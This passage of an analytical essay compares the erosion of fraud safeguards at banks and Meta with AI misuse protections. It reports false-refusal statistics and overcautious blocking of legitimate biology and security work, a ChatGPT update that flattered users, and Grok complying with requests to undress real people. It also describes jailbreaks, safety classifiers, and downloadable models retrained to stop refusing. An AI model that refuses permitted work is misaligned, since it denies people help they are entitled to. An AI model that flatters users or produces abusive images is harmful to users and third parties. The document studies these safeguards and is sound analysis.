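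Fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest. Frontier Economics treats this as a sign that the rule worked, although firms with an unusually bad year often improve the next year anyway. The rule took effect for all firms at the same time, so there was no group of exempt firms to compare them with.

The regulator had also begun publishing each large bank's fraud and refund figures in October 2023. Banks used them to compare themselves with competitors, but said they were not a main reason for investing in fraud prevention. There was no clear evidence that customers left the worst performers. The publicity seems to have influenced banks much less than having to pay.

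Some critics had predicted that refunds would make customers reckless. Firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, which is reassuring. But this is weak evidence against the prediction, because only 24% of consumers knew about the refund policy, and it couldn't have made the others careless.

The rule cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for prevention and handling claims. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a benefit of £17 million to £29 million. But losses to international scams, which the rule doesn't cover, grew by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that growth, and if scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as others, the net effect is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics thinks the true figure is probably positive, because fraud might have grown without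 the rule.

Banks also pay for scams that begin on other companies' services. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases began on online platforms and another 16% on phone networks. Under this rule, a platform that sells an advert to a scammer owes nothing when the victim's bank pays the refund.

### Two-step authentication in Europe

European law generally requires payment companies to confirm an electronic payment with two kinds of evidence, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. The rule took effect in September 2019, though regulators gave online shops more time.

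Shops could already add a similar step through 3D Secure, which asks the card's issuer to check the buyer, and those that did could usually pass the cost of fraud to the issuer. Many still had a good reason not to use it, because it could lose them sales. Before the rule applied, the fraud-prevention company Ravelin found that about a fifth of payments sent through 3D Secure were lost and that the step took 37 seconds on average, according to FF News.

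Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shop earns €10 on each €100 order and that one order in 200 is fraudulent. For every 100 orders, the extra step would save about €50 in fraud but lose 20 sales, which would have earned €200. Suppose also that 16 of those 20 shoppers went to an easier shop instead. If every shop had to use the step, those 16 would still buy somewhere, and shops as a group would lose only four sales, or €40 in earnings. The step would then save more than it lost, even though it would be no better at stopping fraud.

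More recent evidence on lost sales comes mainly from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Forter (2026), which sells fraud-prevention software, reports that the fashion retailer ASOS kept failed and abandoned payments to 3%. But ASOS had also cut the number of times it challenged customers by 83%, and Forter had a strong incentive to pick a successful client. Comparing that 3% with Ravelin's 20% would therefore greatly exaggerate how much the step itself has improved.

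The rule has exemptions that let shops legally ask for the second step less often. A payment company may skip that step on low-risk payments if its overall fraud rate is low enough. This gives its sales staff a reason to want good fraud detection, because too much fraud would bring the step back.

Fraud rates before and after the rule are also hard to compare. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, has full figures for the European Economic Area only from 2022, when the check was already in force. In 2024, fraud accounted for 0.033% of the value of card payments, or €33 in every €100,000. The rate was about 17 times the domestic rate when the other party was outside the area, where the check may not apply.

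That gap is probably too large for the check alone to explain. Cross-border purchases can be riskier for other reasons, such as unfamiliar sellers and the difficulty of pursuing a thief abroad. But card payments that went through the check also had less fraud than those that didn't. Bank transfers that went through the check had more fraud, probably because banks use it most on large or suspicious transfers.

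The check does little against a scammer who persuades the customer to pay. Ruth would enter the code herself, believing she was securing a flat. This kind of manipulation accounted for more than half the value of fraudulent transfers in 2024. In France it grew sharply from 2021 to 2023, then levelled off at 32% of all payment fraud by value in 2024, according to the Banque de France (2025). European customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers that year, so their banks had much less to gain from stopping this kind of fraud than British banks now do.

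### Why Meta did not verify its advertisers

Identity checks on advertisers are another safeguard that a whole industry could share. After foreign accounts posing as Americans bought political adverts during the 2016 election, Facebook began requiring political advertisers in the United States to show an identity document and confirm an American address. Rob Leathern, who ran that work, told Reuters that he had expected the company to extend the checks to more advertisers.

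Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90%. Meta did not follow. According to internal documents that Reuters described in December 2025, universal verification would cost Meta about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue from blocking advertisers who did not pass. Based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, the lost revenue would be up to $7.9 billion a year. Meta expected fines of at most $1 billion for scam adverts.

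Managers also worried that fewer businesses would pay for Meta's verified badge if every advertiser had to prove its identity anyway. The badge came with customer support and protection against impersonation, and cost up to $349.99 a month.

Meta's staff were confident that verifying advertisers would help. In 2022 they found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company routinely disables such accounts, some on their first day. According to the documents, Meta could have introduced verification in any country within six weeks. Instead it chose a "reactive only" stance, lobbying against rules that would require verification and verifying all advertisers only where the law required it.

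Google's decision put some pressure on Meta. In a November 2024 document, Meta described the decision as "recalibrating industry and regulatory expectations". In an internal review in April 2025, Meta examined forums where fraudsters discuss their trade and concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google, according to the reporting republished by The Pulitzer Prizes. The review gave no reason, so verification may be only part of the explanation. Google's example was not enough to change Meta's policy while Meta could keep the revenue.

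### Taiwan's $180,000 fine

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 that required platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time and got it, but did not satisfy regulators in the following months. In 2024 the regulators extended the requirement to all advertisers and, according to Meta's staff, threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advert.

Meta calculated that adverts that broke its rules brought in about $342 million of its yearly advertising revenue in Taiwan. Fines on 1,900 adverts would have cancelled out that revenue. Staff worked out that the penalties for disobeying would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, so leaving the country would be cheaper. Meta hurried to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

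Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations. This small total is consistent with an effective penalty, because a company that changes its behaviour to avoid fines commits few violations. The size of each fine mattered more here than the amount Taiwan collected.

Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that investment scam adverts had fallen by 96% over the past year and impersonation adverts by 94%. In its tests, Meta found that verification immediately cut scam adverts in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%.

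Taiwan's figures cover two kinds of scam that the government was targeting, while Meta's appears to cover scam adverts in general. If those two kinds made up 30% of all scam adverts and fell by 95% while the rest did not change, the total would fall by 28.5%. The ministry also measured a year in which it introduced its own AI scanner and a public site for reporting adverts, whereas Meta was testing the immediate effect of verification. Meta's figure is therefore the better guide to what verification does by itself. If the ministry counted accurately, its figures are the better guide to what a determined government can do with several tools.

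Neither figure includes what happened in other countries. Many advertisers let Meta's software divide their budget among several countries. If a swindler spends $1,000 across five countries and Taiwan blocks his adverts, the software can spend $250 in each of the other four instead of $200 in each of the five. Meta still earns $1,000, and people in the other four countries see more of his adverts.

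In Meta's experiments, blocking adverts in one country shifted them to others. According to a March 2025 document, revenue from adverts blocked in Taiwan was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and "This would go for harm as well." Meta therefore recovered much of its lost Taiwanese revenue in other countries. Staff concluded that verification had to be global to reduce scams rather than move them. Briefing notes for Mark Zuckerberg warned that regulators in the countries receiving these adverts would probably crack down too, though Reuters could not establish whether he saw the notes.

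To get ahead of regulators, Meta's policy staff planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025. Acting first would have let the company set its own definitions and timetable. Meta postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. The documents record that the leadership changed its mind but give no reason.

Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside more effective tools. Meta's tests partly support him, since a 29% fall leaves most scam adverts in place. In Taiwan, advertisers who had submitted their details still produced half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones. Stone also denied that Meta tries to stall or weaken regulation. He said that verified advertisers now bring in 70% of its revenue (the documents give 55% for 2024) and that user reports of scams had halved in a year.

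### The searches that Japan's regulators ran

Japan was considering a similar rule in 2024, and its regulators were checking Meta's performance by searching for keywords in the Ad Library, Meta's public database of adverts, and looking at how many scams came up. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for most, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent.

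By the end of the clean-up, staff were finding fewer than 100 fraudulent adverts a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator said in an interview that fraudulent adverts were decreasing. Japan did not make verification compulsory, although the documents don't prove that the clean-up was the reason.

Stone said there is nothing misleading about this, because Meta removes the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. He is right that each deletion protects somebody, but the deletions also make the searches a bad measure of the scam adverts that remain. If 100 of 1,000 scam adverts match the popular keywords and Meta deletes those 100, a regulator searching for those keywords finds none, while users can still be shown the other 900. According to the documents, the aim was to make the material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". A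 regulator would learn more from a random sample of the adverts that users saw, because Meta could not know in advance which ones to delete.

Meta later used the method elsewhere and wrote a "playbook" for delaying verification. Under the playbook, staff would offer a voluntary scheme a year before an expected law and ask for time to see whether it worked. Six months later, Meta would require verification from new and risky advertisers. If a full requirement came anyway, staff would ask for an extension. In Hong Kong, Meta's staff helped regulators draft a voluntary anti-scam charter, which Google also signed. A Meta lobbyist wrote that the final text "does not introduce new commitments". Google said it had joined independently because it thought the charter would help customers.

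### Fines that are too small and cases that end early

Few regulators have threatened penalties on the scale of Taiwan's. Block's penalty in New York, for example, equaled only a few days of Cash App's gross profit. The growth caps on Wells Fargo and TD Bank were harder to treat as a cost of doing business, because they restricted the expansion that executives wanted.

Even a large penalty deters little if the company doubts that anyone will impose it. If the chance of a $1 billion penalty falls from one in two to one in twenty, the expected cost falls from $500 million to $50 million. That chance can fall quickly. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped its case over Zelle less than three months after filing it, and New York's attorney general sued instead. A company facing several independent enforcers gains less when one changes course, but it also has to defend itself several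 times over the same conduct.

Compulsory refunds depend less on anyone deciding to sue, because each claim costs the bank money. But a government can still rewrite the rule. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) said it planned to open a formal consultation on Britain's scheme in December 2026, after finding that banks applied it inconsistently.

### Honest customers on the wrong side of a rule

An outside rule can also make a company too cautious. British banks now pay when they let a scam through, but not when they delay an honest payment. Frontier Economics found that stronger controls seem to have added friction in some cases, with limited evidence of serious wider harm. It could not put a price on that friction, so its estimated net benefit of £17 million to £29 million excludes it. If banks delayed ten million honest payments a year and each delay cost the customer £2, the £20 million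 total would cancel most or all of that benefit.

The design of Taiwan's fine reduces this danger for some advertisers, because the fine applies only to unverified adverts. Suppose an honest advertiser is worth $1,900 to Meta. With a possible fine of $180,000, Meta has a financial reason to turn away any unverified advertiser with more than about a 1% chance of being a scammer, which would shut out a great many honest ones. An honest business can avoid this by proving who it is. But the fine gives Meta no reason to stop a scammer who has passed the identity check, and it doesn't help honest people whom the check wrongly rejects.

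## What the cases predict for protections against AI misuse

AI developers, like payment apps, serve millions of strangers, a few of whom want help with fraud, hacking or weapons. A misuse protection is a safeguard meant to stop people from using an AI product to harm others. It can fail by letting a harmful request through or by declining a harmless one, called a false refusal.

### How a chatbot screens a request

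Suppose a microbiology student asks a chatbot why a virus keeps dying in his cell cultures. A good answer would help him finish his project, but it would also help someone trying to grow the virus as a weapon.

Developers can protect against misuse by training the model on examples of harmful requests and rewarding it for refusing them. This adds little to the cost of each answer, but it can make the model refuse more harmless requests too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous biology prompts in a test, compared with 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. False refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2% of benign prompts. Anthropic saw the same pattern when it tested its Claude Sonnet 5 model on coding requests related to hacking. The trade-off is not fixed, though. On a wider range of sensitive topics, Astra gave safer answers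 and also made fewer unnecessary refusals, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

People can sometimes get round this training with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model ignore it, so developers add classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations and added 23.7% to computing costs.

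*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the newer version, which works in two stages. A probe that uses very little computing reads the model's internal activity during every exchange. If something looks suspicious, a stronger classifier examines the question and answer together. The probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it only passes exchanges on for a closer look. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing and a false refusal rate of 0.05% over a month of real use. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts.

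Classifiers can also cause delays. OpenAI's system sometimes pauses an answer partway through while a second check for harmful content runs. If Daniel's question is innocent, the answer resumes after a moment.

With stricter settings, models refuse more legitimate requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but false refusals also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. Tests like this can include far more borderline questions than ordinary users ask, so these rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%.

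A product can pass a question to a weaker model instead of refusing to answer. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, in June 2026. The arrangement hurt the model in independent test rankings, which customers use to choose a model. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%, which took it from second place to 94th.

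Developers also monitor accounts, because a person whose request fails can try again. If a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 40% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI reviews accounts that trigger repeated warnings, sometimes by hand, and may restrict or ban them.

Some honest users get banned. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and reversed 1,000 bans (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. These figures don't show how many bans were mistaken, since an honest user may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing. The judge in Amazon's case made the same point about customers who never asked for refunds.

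Finally, some services require an identity check. Anthropic was introducing one for "a few use cases" in April 2026, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. OpenAI reserves some security work for verified users. In its tests, Astra with verified users' access completed 92% of tasks that involved demonstrating how to exploit a software flaw. Without that access, it completed 2.4%. An honest security researcher who declines verification therefore loses most of that help. Neither company appears to publish how many people give up at the identity check, so the number of lost sign-ups is unknown.

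### Ten more malicious requests

Suppose an AI product receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. The developer can run its classifier at either of two settings. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests stopped | 95 | 85 |
| Malicious requests admitted | 5 | 15 |
| Harmless requests refused | about 10,000 | about 5,000 |

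The loose setting satisfies 5,000 users but also lets through ten more malicious requests. No usage metric records those ten as a problem, because they look like requests from satisfied customers, much as a child's unwanted purchase looked to Facebook like a sale.

Under the rule of thumb for A/B tests, the developer would need about 48,000 requests per group to detect the fall in false refusals and about 16 million per group to detect the rise in malicious requests admitted. A large developer could run a test that big, but it would also have to identify which of the admitted requests were malicious, which its software had failed to do when it admitted them.

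AI developers have a remedy that payment apps mostly lack. They can send their own product 1,000 malicious test requests at each setting. About 50 would get through the strict setting and 150 through the loose one, a difference that is easy to see. But the test covers only the attacks testers think of, and it helps only if someone with authority over the release cares about the result.

The loose setting may be the right choice, depending on how much harm the average malicious request does. If each false refusal costs the user and the developer a combined $1, the change is worth $5,000, which outweighs the harm unless the average malicious request does more than $500 of damage. Many clumsy attempts at a scam message would do less. But if one in a million of the malicious requests allowed through led to a $10 billion disaster, the average harm would be $10,000 per request, and the loose setting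 would do 20 times as much harm as good.

Loosening matters more when an attacker needs several answers. OpenAI expects that someone making a biological weapon would need repeated help, so it worries less about a single bad answer. If an attacker needs five answers and gets one independent try at each, the chance of getting all five is about 1 in 3 million under the strict setting and 1 in 13,000 under the loose one. In practice the tries may not be independent, because one "universal" jailbreak can work on every question. This is why developers put so much effort into finding these jailbreaks before attackers do.

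### Who pays when a protection fails

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes incentives much like those on consumer platforms. Many harms from AI fall on third parties. If somebody uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a classmate, the classmate suffers, and the developer may lose nothing. A developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. It is also unclear how far existing law would make developers pay for harm, because harm is hard to trace to one design choice and several companies may share responsibility for a product.

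In the threshold formula, all this makes L, the developer's loss from admitting a bad request, small or at least uncertain. But developers who have an incentive to weaken protections won't necessarily do it. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, their own rules on the tests and protections a powerful model needs before release. Most of these rules were voluntary. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and they note that outsiders have little information to check the newer ones.

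### Five predictions

The platform cases suggest five predictions. Each compares some protections or customers with others, or describes how promises will change, so it can turn out wrong even if protections improve overall.

1. Protections weaken first where third parties bear the harm. The threshold formula predicts this, and Meta's 95% rule fits it. A developer should therefore loosen its checks on scam messages or fake sexual images before its checks on stolen payment cards, which cost it money directly. The prediction fails if protections for outsiders hold up as well as those that protect the developer and its paying users.

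2. Human review lags behind usage. TD Bank's flat budget and Cash App's alert backlog show how this happens. In an AI company, the work most at risk is handling appeals, reading abuse reports and investigating accounts. Appeals to Anthropic rose by about half between the first and second halves of 2025, but the published counts don't show how long people waited. The prediction fails if waiting times stay flat while usage doubles.

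3. Valuable customers get exceptions. The mechanism is lost revenue, as with Meta's biggest advertisers. Verified-access schemes make this prediction harder to test, because they grant exceptions on purpose. The prediction fails if exceptions depend on identity and need, so that a small university laboratory gets the same access as a large corporate customer with similar credentials.

4. Promises become conditional on what rivals do. The two payment apps faced the same pressure over their identity checks. Anthropic already sets part of its cybersecurity classifier by comparison with other products. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, and is more willing to allow the rest. This is sensible, because a block does little good if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, but it also lets a rival's decision loosen Anthropic's rule.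 The prediction fails if developers keep their promises unchanged after a rival releases a comparable model without the same protections.

5. Protections backed by outside penalties last longest. Taiwan's threat of fines, which made Meta verify its advertisers, is the clearest precedent. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents, but it doesn't fix how many harmful requests a classifier must catch. If the prediction is right, developers will keep publishing frameworks and feel freer to change what they promise in them. It fails if voluntary protections last as long as those the law enforces.

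### A single failure could be a catastrophe

AI developers could be more careful than any platform in the earlier cases, because they may not get a second chance if their product helps somebody start an epidemic. A payment app can survive thousands of frauds and learn from them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%.

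Amazon's password prompts had changed in the opposite direction, from lax to strict. But Anthropic's strict block also served growth. The company says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A broad block can therefore help sales staff by getting a product out sooner, but they have good reason to want the block narrowed after launch.

A developer's financial incentive to prevent a catastrophe is also limited, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a protection removes a yearly 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and the developer is worth $200 billion. The protection saves society $1 billion a year on average but saves the developer at most $200 million. If it costs $500 million a year, the developer would save money by dropping it, even though society would lose. As with the shuttle, years without a disaster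 would be weak evidence for or against the protection.

### Computing instead of staff

The second prediction should fail for automatic screening, even if it holds for appeals and investigations. TD Bank needed more analysts as it processed more payments, whereas a classifier needs more computing power, which a developer can buy with the extra revenue as usage grows.

Cost pressure doesn't disappear, however. At Anthropic's original overhead of 23.7%, serving 10 million screened requests used as much computing as serving 12.4 million unscreened ones. At 1%, the figure is 10.1 million, so switching the classifier off would save little. Some human work also remains, because OpenAI trains and tunes one kind of classifier separately for each model, and that work grows with the number of models it releases.

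### Better classifiers

A company that improves its classifier can reduce false refusals without letting through more harmful requests. The false refusal rate Anthropic measured fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, which is equivalent to a fall from 38,000 to 5,000 false refusals per 10 million harmless requests. Anthropic measured the two rates on different traffic, so the comparison is rough, but the improvement is probably large. Pressure to loosen a protection should weaken when the protection annoys so few people.

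Erosion is also hard to recognise because refusals could fall either because the classifier has become more accurate or because the developer has lowered its standards. Anthropic says that its new biology classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but its announcement gives no catch rates for the old and new versions. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need to know how often each version misses harmful requests and how often it blocks harmless ones.

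Developers can also use an improvement to be more cautious. In September 2026 Anthropic widened the range of borderline cybersecurity requests that it blocks in Fable 5.1, because the model was better at hacking. Even so, it expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first. Both companies were tightening protections as their models became more dangerous, which the theory of drift would not predict. The platform cases suggest checking whether those limits last after a year or two without a serious incident.

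### Models that anyone can download

Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model privately, without the developer's classifiers or account monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing. The developer can't recall the copies. Nobody could download Cash App and run it without Block's checks in this way.

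For these models, the important decisions come before release. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent malicious retraining ten times as effectively as defences added later, though it may also remove useful knowledge. Growth targets can influence what a company removes and whether it publishes the model, but after release a product team has no checks left to loosen.

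Downloadable models also limit what protections on other products can achieve. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones on prominent tests. If that gap holds, a company that blocks a dangerous new ability may delay attackers by only about a year, unless developers of downloadable models keep that ability out of them. The delay could still help, for instance by giving defenders time to repair software flaws before attackers can find them. But as downloadable rivals catch up, a product team can more easily argue that the block no longer protects anyone.

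## Consumer chatbots and image generators in 2025 and 2026

Some safeguards protect users, such as those that keep a chatbot from agreeing with a user's delusions. Others protect third parties, such as those that keep an image generator from undressing a photograph of a user's colleague. Strictly, only safeguards for third parties are misuse protections. The platform cases predict that these will weaken first, which fits what happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. But several protections for users also failed, mostly where users liked what was harming them or could not tell that a protection was gone.

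### The ChatGPT update that won its A/B test

In spring 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. In an A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the New York Times article that gives this account, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

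Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also talked to each new version before its release in what the company called a "vibe check". A team member told the reporters that HH felt off. It praised users extravagantly and was too eager to keep them talking. Three employees said the team set up a channel on Slack, an office messaging service, to discuss this sycophancy.

OpenAI released HH anyway and finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. Users complained immediately. When one asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

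OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), mostly matches that of the employees. OpenAI admits that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and that it launched the model anyway because users in the test liked it. It calls this "the wrong call". The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style, whereas the employees describe a discussion of sycophancy itself.

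OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and making answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. Because people tend to like agreement, this probably weakened the part of the score that had limited sycophancy. The A/B test then measured whether users liked the result, so it had the same bias as the training, and a larger test would not have removed that bias.

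OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a teenager in California who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. After his parents sued OpenAI in August, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

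### New grounds for blocking a release

When OpenAI released HH, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. At this stage, outsiders therefore had better formal protection than users, the opposite of the prediction.

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems of personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so on testers' judgement alone if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". On paper this is a veto over releases, but the announcement does not name anyone who can use it. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

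OpenAI has kept up the wider testing. Its October 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, includes separate evaluations for users under 18 and for simulated conversations about mental health. This is some evidence against erosion of safeguards, because a company under pressure to release quickly could have dropped these tests once the scandal had passed.

### GPT-5 and the "Code Orange"

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on October 3 cut the share of unsatisfactory answers to people in distress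 by 65% to 80%, on a measure that OpenAI chose and scored itself.

The company also estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT made worse.

Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The goals in an attached memo included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

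OpenAI's own research gave it a reason to be careful with its target for daily users. With the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use chatbots more. The target also counts someone who asks one question a day the same as someone who talks for hours, so it isn't a target for time spent. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company wants "healthy engagement" and watches whether people return because that shows ChatGPT is useful.

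Also in October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again. He said customers could choose its personality and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations with it. The sequence resembles the cycle of learning and forgetting that Haunschild and her colleagues found in drug companies, but no published evidence shows that OpenAI removed a particular protection to reach the 5% goal. The memo only partly supports the prediction that developers will make promises conditional on their rivals' behaviour. It shows that competition put pressure on a safer product, but OpenAI did not rewrite a promise.

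### Erotica and age checks

OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotic "adult mode" twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI told the Financial Times that it wanted to study the effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment first, Android Authority reports. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

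OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan for adult mode, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the age check misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users under 18, so if that rate applied to all of them, 12 million could have entered adult mode.

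A stricter age check would mistake more adults for teenagers. If ChatGPT had about 700 million adult users a week, misclassifying another 1% of them would restrict seven million people, and many would complain. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult is unlikely to report the error.

OpenAI gave up a feature that could have brought it users and revenue, which counts against a simple theory that growth pressure wears down safeguards. The decision is weaker evidence that voluntary protections last as long as enforced ones, because the company was already facing five lawsuits over deaths by late 2025.

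In August 2026 OpenAI began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). In October Common Sense Media tested it and rated it an unacceptable risk. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the protections OpenAI had described weren't working as promised, and *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the chatbot failed in five key areas. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra applies its limits for minors more consistently than the previous model did. The protections may have improved and still fall short of what OpenAI promised.

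### Grok's images of real people

While OpenAI was making ChatGPT more cautious, xAI was allowing its chatbot, Grok, to be more sexual. The fullest account is *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. It is based on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and the social network X. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the Post's detailed questions.

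Two of those people said Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", which recorded how long people spent talking to Grok. xAI released companion characters with instructions to hold users' attention. One character, Ani, had instructions to be extremely jealous and expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION".

xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when labelling data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. By summer 2025 it had dropped that rule, which is erosion in the strict sense. One worker on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" somebody, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

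In December xAI built its image editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a photograph. X's safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools might produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. The existing filters could do little about this because they found child abuse images mainly by matching them against a database of known ones, which would not include an image that Grok had just made. Safety staff at X also struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact with concerns.

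The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimates that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from December 29, 2025, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Computer Weekly reports that a separate AI Forensics study, based on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of images, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. The study did not measure consent, so the 53% includes some pictures that people wanted of themselves.

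Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors made by Grok. He also said that Grok refuses illegal requests and that xAI fixes the fault immediately when somebody tricks Grok. His statements are hard to reconcile with the scale of the estimates, although a sexualised picture may not show nudity and not all of the 3 million would be illegal.

xAI gained users while the women and children in the pictures bore the harm. Downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December. Some of that growth may have come from publicity rather than from people who wanted such images, but at first the episode would have looked like a success in the company's own figures. This case supports the prediction about third parties better than any other consumer case from these two years.

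The case also bears on the prediction that human review will lag behind usage. For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had two or three people, while similar teams at rivals had dozens. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) contrasts that staffing with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users late that year. But the comparison exaggerates the gap, because the team's job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, and X had separate content moderators. xAI began recruiting more safety staff after the scandal.

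### What regulators obtained from X

xAI's first response was to limit image generation to paying accounts. Critics said it was charging for abuse. The limit may have deterred some people, since a payment card helps to identify its owner, but it also fits the prediction that valuable customers get exceptions.

X then said it would stop users from making images of real people in underwear or bikinis "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", and xAI promised the same for the Grok app. The Post found that Americans could still make such images in the app. Meta had similarly verified all advertisers only where the law required it. The new limits were imperfect even where they applied. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites tests by Reuters in which Grok still produced sexualised images of people after the user had said those people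 did not consent.

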